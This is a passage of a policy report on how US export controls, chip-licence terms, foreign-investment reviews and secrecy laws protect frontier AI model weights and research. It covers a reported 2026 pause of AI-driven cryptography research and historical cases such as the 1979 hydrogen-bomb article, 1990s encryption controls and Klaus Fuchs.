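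The potential indirect losses are larger. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars," because defense contractors and other customers might leave too. Even a $2 billion loss would be about 14 percent of a year's revenue at the February rate. But Anthropic made this estimate itself and assumed that all the restrictions would take effect, including the ban on contractors' unrelated business. The government concedes that this ban had no legal basis.

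Suppose a developer makes a 20 percent profit, or $40 million, on a $200 million contract. If the contract required the $50 million security program from the earlier example, the developer would buy it, because the profit and the $15 million in avoided losses add up to $55 million. The developer would not buy a high-security section of a campus, which costs about $500 million. Even if it prevented every theft, it would save the developer only $20 million, bringing the total gain to $60 million. To get that level of protection, the Pentagon would have to offer much larger contracts or pay for the security directly.

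## How do export and ownership rules keep models out of foreign hands?

Contract terms bind only developers that want government business, but export and ownership rules apply to any US developer that sends technology abroad, shows it to foreign staff or takes foreign money. Officials designed these rules to govern voluntary deals, not to stop theft, but spies can also use such deals to gain access.

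### When does sharing technology count as an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a control list of commercial technologies with military uses. Whether a company needs a license to export a listed item depends on the item, the destination and the user. *Part 734* of BIS's regulations defines exports to include any transmission out of the country, such as emailing a file abroad.

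A company can export technology without it leaving the United States. If a developer in San Francisco lets an Indian engineer read controlled source code, or explains a controlled technique to the engineer, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. The destination depends on the engineer's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so someone born in China who became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. US permanent residents do not count as foreign.

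Storing encrypted data abroad generally doesn't count as an export. A developer could keep an encrypted backup of its weights on a server in Singapore if nobody else has the key. It could not deliberately store the backup in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This exception doesn't help a developer run a model abroad, because the computers there have to decrypt the weights first.

The rules also exclude published technology, so a developer that posts weights online for anyone to copy and pass on needs no license, even if a foreign military downloads them. A license cannot control a file that is already public, and restricting publication raises free-speech problems that US courts confronted in the 1990s over cryptography. A developer could still need a license to share unpublished weights with one trusted partner abroad.

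### The 2025 rule on closed weights

Days before Biden left office in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its export control list. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025) argued that such models could help people build weapons of mass destruction and carry out powerful cyberattacks. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. California later used the same threshold in SB 53.

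The threshold could rise but not fall. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the rule did not cover a model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best model published for anyone to download. If matching that model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a license.

Exporting covered weights to any country required a license. BIS would normally refuse one unless the recipient was based in the United States or one of 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Companies from those places could also store weights in most other countries without a license, if the site met certain security conditions:

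- The data center had to meet FedRAMP High requirements, and an accredited assessor had to confirm this every year. Weights and secret training techniques counted as highly sensitive information.
- The server area could have no windows. The site needed either roving guards at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
- Weights had to stay on machines that no other organization used.
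- The operator had to limit how fast data could leave through every interface to the weights. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, it could offer only narrow, closely reviewed functions.
- People who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services could not enter unescorted. Former employees of Chinese companies needed extra vetting.

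The six-month test was so strict that almost any commercial service would have had to use the narrow functions. A connection of only about 0.5 megabits per second could transmit a one-terabyte model in six months, and it would serve roughly 320 users at the rate assumed earlier for text.

The security level depended on the developer's own model weights, rather than on government data as in an ordinary FedRAMP approval. The staff rules were also based on where people had worked rather than where they were born.

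But the conditions applied only to sites abroad, because moving weights within the United States is not an export. A developer could have faced stricter legal requirements for a copy in Abu Dhabi than for the original in California. The rule also exempted regular employees of US and partner-country companies from deemed-export licensing. This exemption may have spared developers from having to take many foreign researchers off their most advanced models, but it also meant the rule did little about spies on a developer's own staff.

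### Does any current rule cover weights?

Companies never had to follow the security conditions. The rule gave them until May 2025 to comply with most of its requirements and until January 2026 to meet the conditions for storing weights. On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and told its staff not to enforce it.

The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that the department should have sent to Congress. BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

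BIS repealed most of the rule on November 19, 2026. The repeal deleted the control-list category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No category on the public list now specifically covers weights.

Closed weights are subject to some export rules. US technology that is not on the control list usually still needs a license for embargoed countries, blacklisted companies and some military or weapons uses. BIS can also impose license requirements on individual companies by letter, without publishing them. The June 2026 directive that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 resembled a deemed-export control because it covered foreigners inside the United States. It went further by barring them from using the models, not just from seeing the weights.

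### What security terms apply to data centers in the Gulf?

The United States has no general export control on model weights, so its main influence over foreign data centers comes from controlling chip exports. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia need US licenses to buy the large numbers of advanced US chips they want, and the Commerce Department can attach security terms to those licenses. A developer serving customers from a Gulf data center usually has to keep usable weights there, and the license terms may be the only US rules that protect those weights.

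Two sets of approvals show what the terms can cover. In 2024, the department licensed chips for a data center that Microsoft runs in the United Arab Emirates. In November 2025, it approved chip sales to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and Humain, a Saudi state-owned one. Neither set of licenses has been published in full, so the right-hand column relies on company statements, official announcements and news reports.

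| Subject | 2025 rule, never enforced | Gulf approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Reports twice a year on the chips at each site, no transfers to Chinese companies | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain |
| Staff | No unescorted entry for former Chinese government employees | Microsoft had to keep out people with specified ties to arms-embargoed countries, Axios reported |
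| Access to weights | Dedicated machines, limits on outgoing data | Microsoft's president described a possible "vault within a vault" |
| Inspection | Yearly outside assessment, records open to BIS | Security and reporting duties, with few published details |

When officials negotiate each license separately, they can fit the terms to the risks of a particular site. A license for an Emirati company with past ties to Huawei, for example, might require it to remove Chinese equipment, as G42 reportedly agreed to do before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. But outsiders can't compare the terms or tell whether officials gave easier ones to a company they favor.

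Enforcement also depends on the host government. BIS can inspect shipments abroad, but its officers have to respect local law. They could find a missing rack of chips by counting, but not discover that way that a technician had copied the weights. The US government's strongest threat is to refuse the next shipment, which works only while the buyer wants more chips.

### The remote-access rule

A Chinese company that cannot import advanced chips can rent them in another country. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The November 2026 rule narrowed this gap. BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. The rule came soon after the allegations about Nvidia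 and Megaspeed, and Dille (2026) describes it as the first policy response to them in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*.

An exporter now needs a license to supply chips to a data center if it knows the center will use them to provide significant computing power to companies that are based in, or have owners in, China and other arms-embargoed countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how much calculation a chip can do. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Operators must add together the computing power of data centers that work as one system. Operators that already exceed the limit have until about February 17, 2027, to get a license, or BIS may restrict their future supplies.

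The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS fears buyers will divert them. It largely exempts US-owned buyers.

The limit on rented chips makes stolen weights harder to exploit on a large scale, but not harder to steal. A one-terabyte model needs about 16 H100s to run, with some memory to spare, so a thief could run around 47 copies on rented chips without reaching the limit. That would be enough for spying or hacking, though not for a popular public service. The thief could also use chips inside China. In January 2026, BIS agreed in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) to consider allowing sales of some advanced chips there. The text filed with the Federal Register caps shipments of each product at half the amount sold for use in the United States and requires buyers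 to screen remote users.

The remote-access rule does not cover distillation either, because it controls chips and a distiller needs only answers from a US model. According to Wiley's alert, BIS has long held that letting a foreigner use software on a US server is not an export if the person cannot download the software or obtain its code. A Chinese company could therefore distill a US model in breach of the developer's terms of service without violating export law.

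### When can the government review a foreign investment?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of a US company. Since a 2018 law, it can also review some smaller stakes in companies that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. There is no minimum size. For these companies, a small stake falls within the committee's reach if the investor gets any of three things:

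- access to technical information that is not public, such as how to design or train a product;
- a board seat, an observer's seat or the right to nominate a director;
- a say in important decisions about the technology or data.

Financial statements do not count as technical information. An investor that receives only shares and financial reports normally stays outside the committee's authority.

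The committee has 45 days for a first review and can take another 45 for an investigation. Most cases that raise concerns end in a mitigation agreement. The company might promise to keep the investor away from certain systems, appoint a government-approved security officer and pay an outside monitor. If no agreement is good enough, the president can block the deal or order the investor to sell. The committee can also review deals that nobody reported to it.

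Repealing the export control on model weights made the committee's authority over small foreign stakes in AI developers less certain and let more investors decide for themselves whether to report a deal. What counts as "critical technology" depends largely on the export control list. BIS had listed closed weights under "regional stability," one of the reasons for control that makes an item critical. Under that listing, a developer with covered weights would clearly have qualified as a critical-technology company, and some foreign investors would have had to report their deals in advance. The committee can probably still review investments in the big developers on other grounds, because some design advanced chips and their chatbots collect health information from millions of people.

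A February 2025 White House memorandum said that mitigation agreements should generally consist of specific steps that a company can finish, instead of permanent and expensive duties. That approach suits a company that has to sell one sensitive division better than it suits an AI developer, which would need to keep an investor away from each new model.

### How do cleared companies limit foreign owners?

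Companies with facility clearances face a separate check for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). They must disclose, among other things, any foreign holder of 5 percent or more of their shares. If the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency finds a risk, it requires a remedy proportionate to the owner's power over the company.

| Remedy | Typical situation | Effect on the foreign owner |
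|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Minority owner that cannot choose a director | The board formally bars it from classified information |
| Security control agreement | Owner with a board seat but no control | Its director serves beside a cleared outside director who watches over security |
| Special security agreement | Owner that controls the company | Outside directors outnumber its own, and the company needs extra approval for the most sensitive secrets |
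| Proxy agreement or voting trust | Controlling owner that officials want out of management | Cleared US citizens vote its shares, and it keeps little beyond the profits |

These remedies all protect classified information, but a foreign shareholder could obey a board resolution and still receive a briefing on how the company trained its latest commercial model. Developers could pass a similar resolution that also bars foreign owners from weights and training methods. The 2025 export rule would have gone part of the way, because it applied the FOCI test to approved data centers abroad that did no classified work. That test covered only influence from China and other arms-embargoed countries, so Gulf ownership would not have been a problem in itself.

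### A small stake in practice

Suppose a Gulf state fund pays $6 billion for 2 percent of a US developer worth $300 billion. If the fund gets only shares and financial reports, CFIUS probably has no authority over the purchase. The stake is also below the 5 percent threshold at which a cleared company must disclose foreign ownership. If inspectors learned of the stake and were concerned, the usual remedy would be a board resolution.

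Suppose the fund also gets an observer at board meetings and quarterly briefings on unreleased models. CFIUS can review the deal if the developer falls into one of the three sensitive categories. If CFIUS accepted a filing on January 4, 2027, it would have until early April to finish. The committee might let the fund keep its shares but remove the observer and limit the briefings to finances. These conditions would place almost no burden on the developer, and the fund would lose only information it did not need to earn a return.

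Finally, suppose the fund's government also offers the developer a data center in that government's own country. The data center would then be a bigger risk than the shares, because that government controls the local police, the power supply and the staff's visas. CFIUS reviews investments in US businesses, so it might never examine the hosting contract. The Commerce Department could set terms through the chip license, but only if its officials and CFIUS's shared information.

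A fund can also influence a developer without formal rights. A developer that hopes for another $6 billion next year has a reason to grant the fund's request for a meeting or a tour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged this risk in a 2025 staff memo that Wired obtained, in which he defended seeking Gulf money. CFIUS and FOCI reviews examine a company's formal ties in detail but are less likely to catch informal favors.

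### Whose money is in frontier developers?

Foreign investors already own parts of most leading US developers:

- **OpenAI.** SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, held more than 10 percent by the end of 2025. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, has also invested.
- **Anthropic.** A company owned by Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi fund, bought about $500 million of shares in 2024 from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. Qatar's state fund invested in 2025, and Singapore's GIC helped lead a $30 billion round in February 2026 that included MGX.
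- **xAI.** Funds from Qatar, Oman and Abu Dhabi have invested, and Humain put in $3 billion shortly before SpaceX took over the company.
- **Google.** Its parent, Alphabet, has been on the stock market since 2004, and Norway's state fund owns roughly 1 percent.

No CFIUS condition on any of these stakes is public, but this is weak evidence that none exists because the law requires the committee to keep its cases confidential. The Defense Department must have examined Anthropic's foreign ties before it granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance, but it has not said whether it required the company to address them.

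The known CFIUS cases involve AI chip companies. A CFIUS review of G42's stake in Cerebras delayed Cerebras's stock market listing. The two companies changed the deal to give G42 non-voting shares, and Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared it. In 2023, Bloomberg reported that CFIUS had made a fund owned by Saudi Aramco sell its shares in Rain AI, a chip startup backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman. CFIUS is evidently willing to act on minority stakes held by Gulf investors, at least where chips are involved.

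Once a developer lists on a stock exchange, anyone can buy its shares without its consent, and investors generally have to disclose a stake publicly only when it exceeds 5 percent. But someone who buys on an exchange gets no private briefings, and early investors usually lose their special rights when a company lists. A 2 percent stake bought on the market therefore probably puts secrets at less risk than a 1 percent stake with a board observer's seat. A listed developer can also raise money from thousands of investors, so it has less need to please one state fund.

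### Do these rules stop theft?

Foreign governments can steal a model by hacking its developer or bribing an engineer, without applying for an export license or buying shares. Export law lets prosecutors add a charge against people who steal listed technology, but it adds little deterrence when the thief is abroad and works for a government. Deemed-export rules can keep some foreign employees from accessing a controlled file, but they do not restrict an American employee who plans to sell it.

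Hosting and ownership conditions can close some routes for insiders. Suppose weights in a foreign data center have a 3 percent chance of being stolen each year, with 1 percentage point from remote hacking and 2 from staff and visitors. If vetting, escorts and dedicated machines stop three-quarters of the insider thefts and none of the hacking, the total falls to 1.5 percent. Limits on outgoing data would also help against hackers. An ownership condition similarly removes an observer who could learn which engineers were worth recruiting.

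The simplest protection is not to send the weights abroad. A developer can serve many foreign customers from US data centers with a slight lag, though some governments require their citizens' data to stay within their borders. Customers in those countries could use a weaker model locally and get the strongest one over a connection to the United States.

### Are the rules worth their cost?

Industry complained mainly that the 2025 rule would make US companies lose sales. Chip and cloud companies warned that customers facing quotas and paperwork would turn to Chinese suppliers, and allied governments also objected. According to GAO, the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the rule partly to protect industry from its harmful effects.

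Most of that cost came from limits on how many chips each country could buy, not from the conditions for protecting model weights. Large cloud companies already run data centers at FedRAMP High for US agencies, so they know how to meet the standard. BIS could have dropped the quotas and kept the security conditions.

Delay is a more serious objection. Suppose a foreign data center costs $10 billion and would bring in $250 million a month. Security measures that add 2 percent to the price cost $200 million, but a six-month delay in the license costs $1.5 billion in revenue. The 2025 rule partly addressed this problem. BIS promised to decide complete applications from US and partner-country companies within 30 days "as appropriate," and an approved company could build in further countries by giving 180 days' notice instead of applying again. Publishing the security terms in advance would save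 more time, because a company could design the building to meet them before it asked for the chips.

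## Can a government make AI models or research secret?

Export rules exclude published research, so officials who want to stop publication need a power to impose secrecy. US law gives them four main ways to do this, but only one, a contract, clearly covers a model that a company trained with its own money.

| Route | When it applies | What it could cover at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Classification under Executive Order 13526 | The government owns, produces or controls the information | Government test results, work for an agency, the government's own copy of a model |
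| Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act | The information concerns nuclear weapons or nuclear material, whoever wrote it | Bomb-design details that a model produces, perhaps the model itself |
| Secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act | Someone applies for a patent | The invention described in the application |
| Contract | The developer agrees | Anything in the agreement |

### How far does each route go?

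**Classification.** Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify information whose disclosure could damage national security, but only if the government owns, controls or produced it, or someone else produced it for the government. If a developer gives the NSA an early copy of a model, the agency can classify its own test results. The order doesn't cover the developer's copy or anything its researchers discover on their own.

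**Restricted Data.** Nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out. In 2001 the Energy Department applied this rule to parts of a uranium enrichment method that Silex Systems, an Australian company, had developed privately. If an AI model combined public physics into a workable bomb design, the design would probably be Restricted Data too. It is much less clear whether the model's weights would be, since the model would produce the design only when someone asked the right question. The law doesn't cover a model that is dangerous because it can hack or break codes.

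**Secrecy orders.** If a defense agency finds that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. Each order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely. Violators risk two years in prison, and inventors can claim compensation. The Federation of American Scientists has counted more than 6,000 orders in force in recent years. Some cover inventions that received no government money. AI developers can avoid these orders by not applying for patents, and many already keep their training methods as trade secrets.

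**Contract.** A company can promise to let officials review its research before publication. Courts enforce such promises strictly. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take former CIA officer Frank Snepp's profits from a book he had published without the review he had agreed to, even though the government did not claim that the book revealed classified information. A contract can also make research eligible for classification, because research that an agency pays for counts as produced for the government.

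Two other laws come close to letting the government make research secret. The Commerce Department's export list covers technology designed for breaking codes. A company might therefore need a license to show unpublished work of this kind to a foreign colleague, although an exception may cover its own employees. In 2023, Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their largest training runs, but Donald Trump revoked that order in 2025. The Act might let officials demand an early look at research, but it would be a weak basis for forbidding publication.

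### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the freelance writer Howard Morland explained how a hydrogen bomb works in an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. He had no clearance and relied on public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The editors sent material to the Energy Department for checking. The department said the material contained Restricted Data, and the government sued to stop publication.

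Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction in March. He feared that a wrong decision against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." While the magazine appealed, a researcher found a weapons report, declassified by mistake, on an open library shelf at Los Alamos. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing similar information by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer. The government dropped its case the next day, and the article appeared in the November issue.

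The injunction held for six months, which suggests a judge may stop a publication if a law specifically covers the subject and the danger is extreme. But no higher court ruled on whether the Constitution allows Restricted Data to cover private work. The order also bound only one publisher, and it became pointless once someone else could assemble the same facts.

### Cryptography from 1978 to 2000

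Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping data private, is a closer parallel to AI because universities and companies do much of the research. In 1978 the patent office imposed secrecy orders on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, and on a radio voice scrambler from a group of Seattle inventors. Both orders provoked public protests, and officials lifted them within months.

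The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publishing them. The NSA could suggest changes, but authors were free to refuse. Many researchers took part, and the agency asked for few changes. The arrangement put little burden on researchers because the NSA objected to passages in finished papers rather than asking people to stop working.

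The encryption controls of the 1990s were tougher, and they failed. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) recounts how the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip in 1993, an encryption device to which government agencies would have held spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration dropped the plan. Export rules also limited most software sold abroad to short keys, which a French student broke in eight days in 1995. In 2015, after those rules had ended, researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to use the weak keys.

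Daniel Bernstein challenged the export rules in court. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program, and the State Department said he needed an arms-export license to publish the code. A federal judge ruled that code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999 by two votes to one. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules in January 2000, before it could do so. In a case brought by law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court ruled that year that the First Amendment protects source code.

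Castro presents the current dispute as a repeat of the 1990s one. The comparison is imperfect, because the 1990s rules kept people from using strong encryption, whereas the NSA is now worried about research on breaking encryption. A ban on that research would leave people using existing encryption with its flaws.

### The 2026 pause

Developers were still publishing attacks in the summer. The known sequence is:

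- **July 28.** Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.
- **October.** Anthropic put AI cryptography research on hold, one source told Reuters. Outsiders had begun to notice a gap. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, asked on October 22 why cryptography was missing from a list of 376 papers by OpenAI.
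- **November.** Google's research came almost to a standstill. On November 30 The Information reported that OpenAI had paused too.
- **December 2.** The NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, new encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.
- **December 3.** The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency also wanted any further work left to a small team that coordinates with it.
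- **December 5.** OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement.
- **December 6.** Reuters reported that the NSA was considering lasting restrictions.
- **December 8.** The NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause.

The joint statement confirms only part of this. In the version Anthropic (2026) published, the companies say they separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the government promptly and consulted it on "what to disclose and when." They restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. The statement does not name any algorithm or mention a pause or a request for one.

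The evidence for the pause therefore comes from anonymous sources. Several news organizations reported it independently, which makes it likely, though they may have spoken to some of the same people. VandeHei could not tell whether all three companies had complied, while Reuters reported that they had. Reuters and the Times both reported that the request came from the NSA itself, which is hard to reconcile with the agency's denial.

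### What the NSA is considering

The fullest account of the proposals is the Reuters story in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). It describes three:

1. People in the AI industry would need a security clearance for sensitive cryptography research.
2. Companies would limit how far customers could use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
3. The NSA would get a first look at significant code-breaking results.

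OpenAI and Anthropic say they are tightening safeguards on their commercial and internal models, so the second proposal partly describes what they do now. The first would change current practice the most. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. No existing law clearly lets the NSA demand clearances for privately funded mathematics, so the agency would probably need consent or a new statute.

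Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backs a strong government role. On a podcast, he called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to treat "who sees what when" as its own decision. But in the longer extract quoted in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he added that people who design new algorithms have to look for attacks on them, and that those attacks may also work on older algorithms. It would therefore be hard to forbid the dangerous research without also slowing work on replacements.

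Others object to the restrictions themselves. Reuters' sources described frustration among cryptographers and AI researchers. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. In their statement, the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports opposition from both major companies and independent experts.

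Some of the distrust concerns the NSA's two jobs, protecting American communications and breaking foreign ones. If the NSA sees a flaw first, it could warn the public or quietly use it. Castro recalls that the NSA secretly influenced a federal standard for generating cryptographic keys, which the standards agency withdrew after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks. Soghoian said outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*).

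The NSA's conduct in December looks more like the shield. VandeHei reports that the agency issued its public warning sooner than even the companies expected. A first-look rule could preserve that behavior by setting a deadline for warning the public that could be extended only if officials outside the NSA agreed.

### How much time does secrecy buy?

A secret result helps only until a rival finds it independently, and estimates of that delay vary widely. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones, while Mowshowitz expects a lag of about 12 months. Anthropic's pause had already lasted about two months. Both estimates are of general ability, so a rival that concentrated on cryptography might catch up sooner.

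Keeping a finding secret has different effects from stopping the research that would produce it. Suppose a US developer would find a flaw in an algorithm on January 1, 2027, if its research continued, and a rival will find the same flaw unaided on October 1. If the US developer finds the flaw, there is a 20 percent chance that spies steal the finding immediately. The table shows how long the rival could exploit the flaw before defenders replaced the algorithm.

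| Situation | If research continues | If research stops |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement starts when defenders learn of the flaw and takes 12 months | 3 months without theft, 12 with it, 4.8 on average | At least 12 months |
| Replacement will be finished on January 1, 2028, in any case | 3 months without theft, 12 with it, 4.8 on average | 3 months |

Continuing the research is better in the first situation because defenders get a warning. Stopping is better in the second because a warning wouldn't help them and a thief would gain nine months.

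The second situation fits old algorithms at companies that are already replacing them. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027. It fits less well elsewhere, since government deadlines run as late as 2035 (Parekh, 2026, *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door*). A specific finding might persuade slower organizations to hurry. The first situation fits the new post-quantum standards, because nobody is preparing to replace those. If the NSA wants a pause, it has a much better case for attacks on the old algorithms than for tests of the new ones.

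Stopping research also does little to address model theft. Mowshowitz notes that China or anyone else could still steal the weights, and that AI companies keep training models that make code-breaking easier. A thief with the weights could run the forbidden experiments in secret. Mowshowitz also fears that undiscovered flaws would build up and then be found quickly once anyone resumed the work.

### Foreign staff and outside checking

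Most foreign researchers could not get clearances, and one of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if officials classified it. The work would be only partly secret, because a researcher who had invented an attack would still remember it. These researchers might also take their next idea to a university or company abroad. Exemptions for named individuals would reduce this damage, but people who had not yet joined a US company could not be sure of getting one.

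Secrecy also makes errors harder to catch. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that outsiders can easily check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code to see whether it recovers keys. A small speedup against a cipher like AES is harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but experts still have to judge whether the theorem means what its authors think it does.

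Outsiders have nothing from the December findings to run or read, and even the official descriptions differed. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) notes that the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its notice, while three federal bodies said in a joint statement the same day that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true if the attack is expensive or few systems are affected, but the public can't tell whether either is the case. Bitcoin lost more than 20 percent of its value, according to Wheatley, although nobody had said whether the flaws affected it.

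Publishing a usable attack could be far worse than any of this. Criminals could run it the same day, while banks and software companies might need months to change their systems. Someone who could forge digital signatures might send malicious updates to millions of computers. Even after the algorithm was replaced, spies could read messages they had recorded earlier.

HAWK was a much easier case because nobody was using it yet. Birch reports that the AI-found weakness cut the work needed to break the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers, he adds, confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme, which publication let them do before anyone depended on it. Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that this "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at finding such weaknesses, because the world is still choosing its new algorithms.

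For algorithms in wide use, a developer could prove that an attack works without revealing the method. Outside cryptographers could publish a test key, for example, and the developer could return a forged signature. That would show that the danger is real and give companies a reason to act. If the attack is still too slow to run, a few trusted outside experts would need to read it in confidence instead.

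### Could secrecy cover all frontier research?

Some people want to go well beyond cryptography. Evan Miyazono, quoted by Mowshowitz, said officials would show they understood AI only when they required clearances for "any capabilities research." In the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would eventually run the most advanced AI work and its core researchers would move into a SCIF. A 2024 report that the State Department commissioned from the consultancy Gladstone AI suggested considering a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, with prison as a possible penalty.

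The most far-reaching version would be an AI equivalent of Restricted Data, under which certain weights or training methods would be secret as soon as they existed. Congress would have to pass it, and defining what it covers would be difficult. The nuclear category covers a narrow field, and the government had done most of the early work in it. AI methods grew out of published papers, and thousands of people around the world already know most of them. A broad definition would make it a crime for an engineer to explain a common technique to a colleague. If the definition were narrow, it would soon fail to cover important methods.

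Weights are easier to define than ideas. A law could exclude ideas and cover only the unpublished weights of models trained with more than a set amount of computing, as the repealed export category did. But a developer has to use its weights to serve customers, so the law would need to permit that and would resemble a security requirement more than a secrecy rule. If it forbade a company to sell its model at all, the company could argue that the government had taken its property and owed compensation, which could run to billions of dollars.

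### What free speech law would allow

US courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Judge Warren treated the hydrogen bomb article differently because Congress had specifically restricted nuclear data and the danger was much greater. A general ban on publishing AI research would have to overcome the 1971 decision without being limited to such a narrow subject.

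A developer's free-speech protection would depend on what it wanted to release. A paper that explains an attack is plainly speech. Courts have also protected source code, but they give the government more room to regulate what code does when run. Weights are further from ordinary speech because they are billions of numbers that no person can read, and no court has settled their status. A rule about who may run certain experiments might survive as a limit on conduct, but a rule that forbade the same people to discuss their results would face a stricter legal test.

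The reported pause avoids these questions if the companies agreed to it voluntarily. Officials may ask a company to keep quiet, but in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held unanimously that they may not use threats against private companies to suppress speech they dislike. A request is hard to tell from a threat when it comes from the Defense Department, which labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a contract dispute. A company that felt threatened could sue, but it would have to disclose a request it may prefer to keep private. Its researchers would have little recourse, because the First Amendment does not stop a private employer from telling its staff what to work on.

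## How well did state security work for nuclear laboratories and defense contractors?

Proposals for securing AI companies usually draw on the security system of either the nuclear weapons laboratories, where the government owns the sites and the secrets, or the defense industry, where private companies guard government data under contract. Both systems have faced foreign spies for decades and have lost important secrets.

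### Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves, who ran the US atomic bomb project in the Second World War, relied on compartmentation, telling people only what their jobs required. Most of the project's more than 100,000 workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, was a partial exception. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded Groves to let scientists from different groups discuss the design because they needed one another's results.

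Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941, arrived at Los Alamos in 1944 with a British team. He worked on the explosives that squeezed the bomb's plutonium core, so his job required access to much of what he gave away. In 1945 he handed a courier a detailed description of the bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949, and historians commonly estimate that espionage sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years.

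Vetting had failed too. In 1934 a German consul told British police that Fuchs was a Communist, but security officers gave little weight to an accusation from a Nazi government. The Americans then accepted Britain's word that Fuchs was reliable. Investigators identified him only in 1949, after US codebreakers read wartime Soviet messages.

Compartmentation may still have limited the damage from other spies. David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, also worked for the Soviets but could give them only crude sketches of parts he had seen. Some of the difference between what he and Fuchs passed on is due to Fuchs's training as a physicist.

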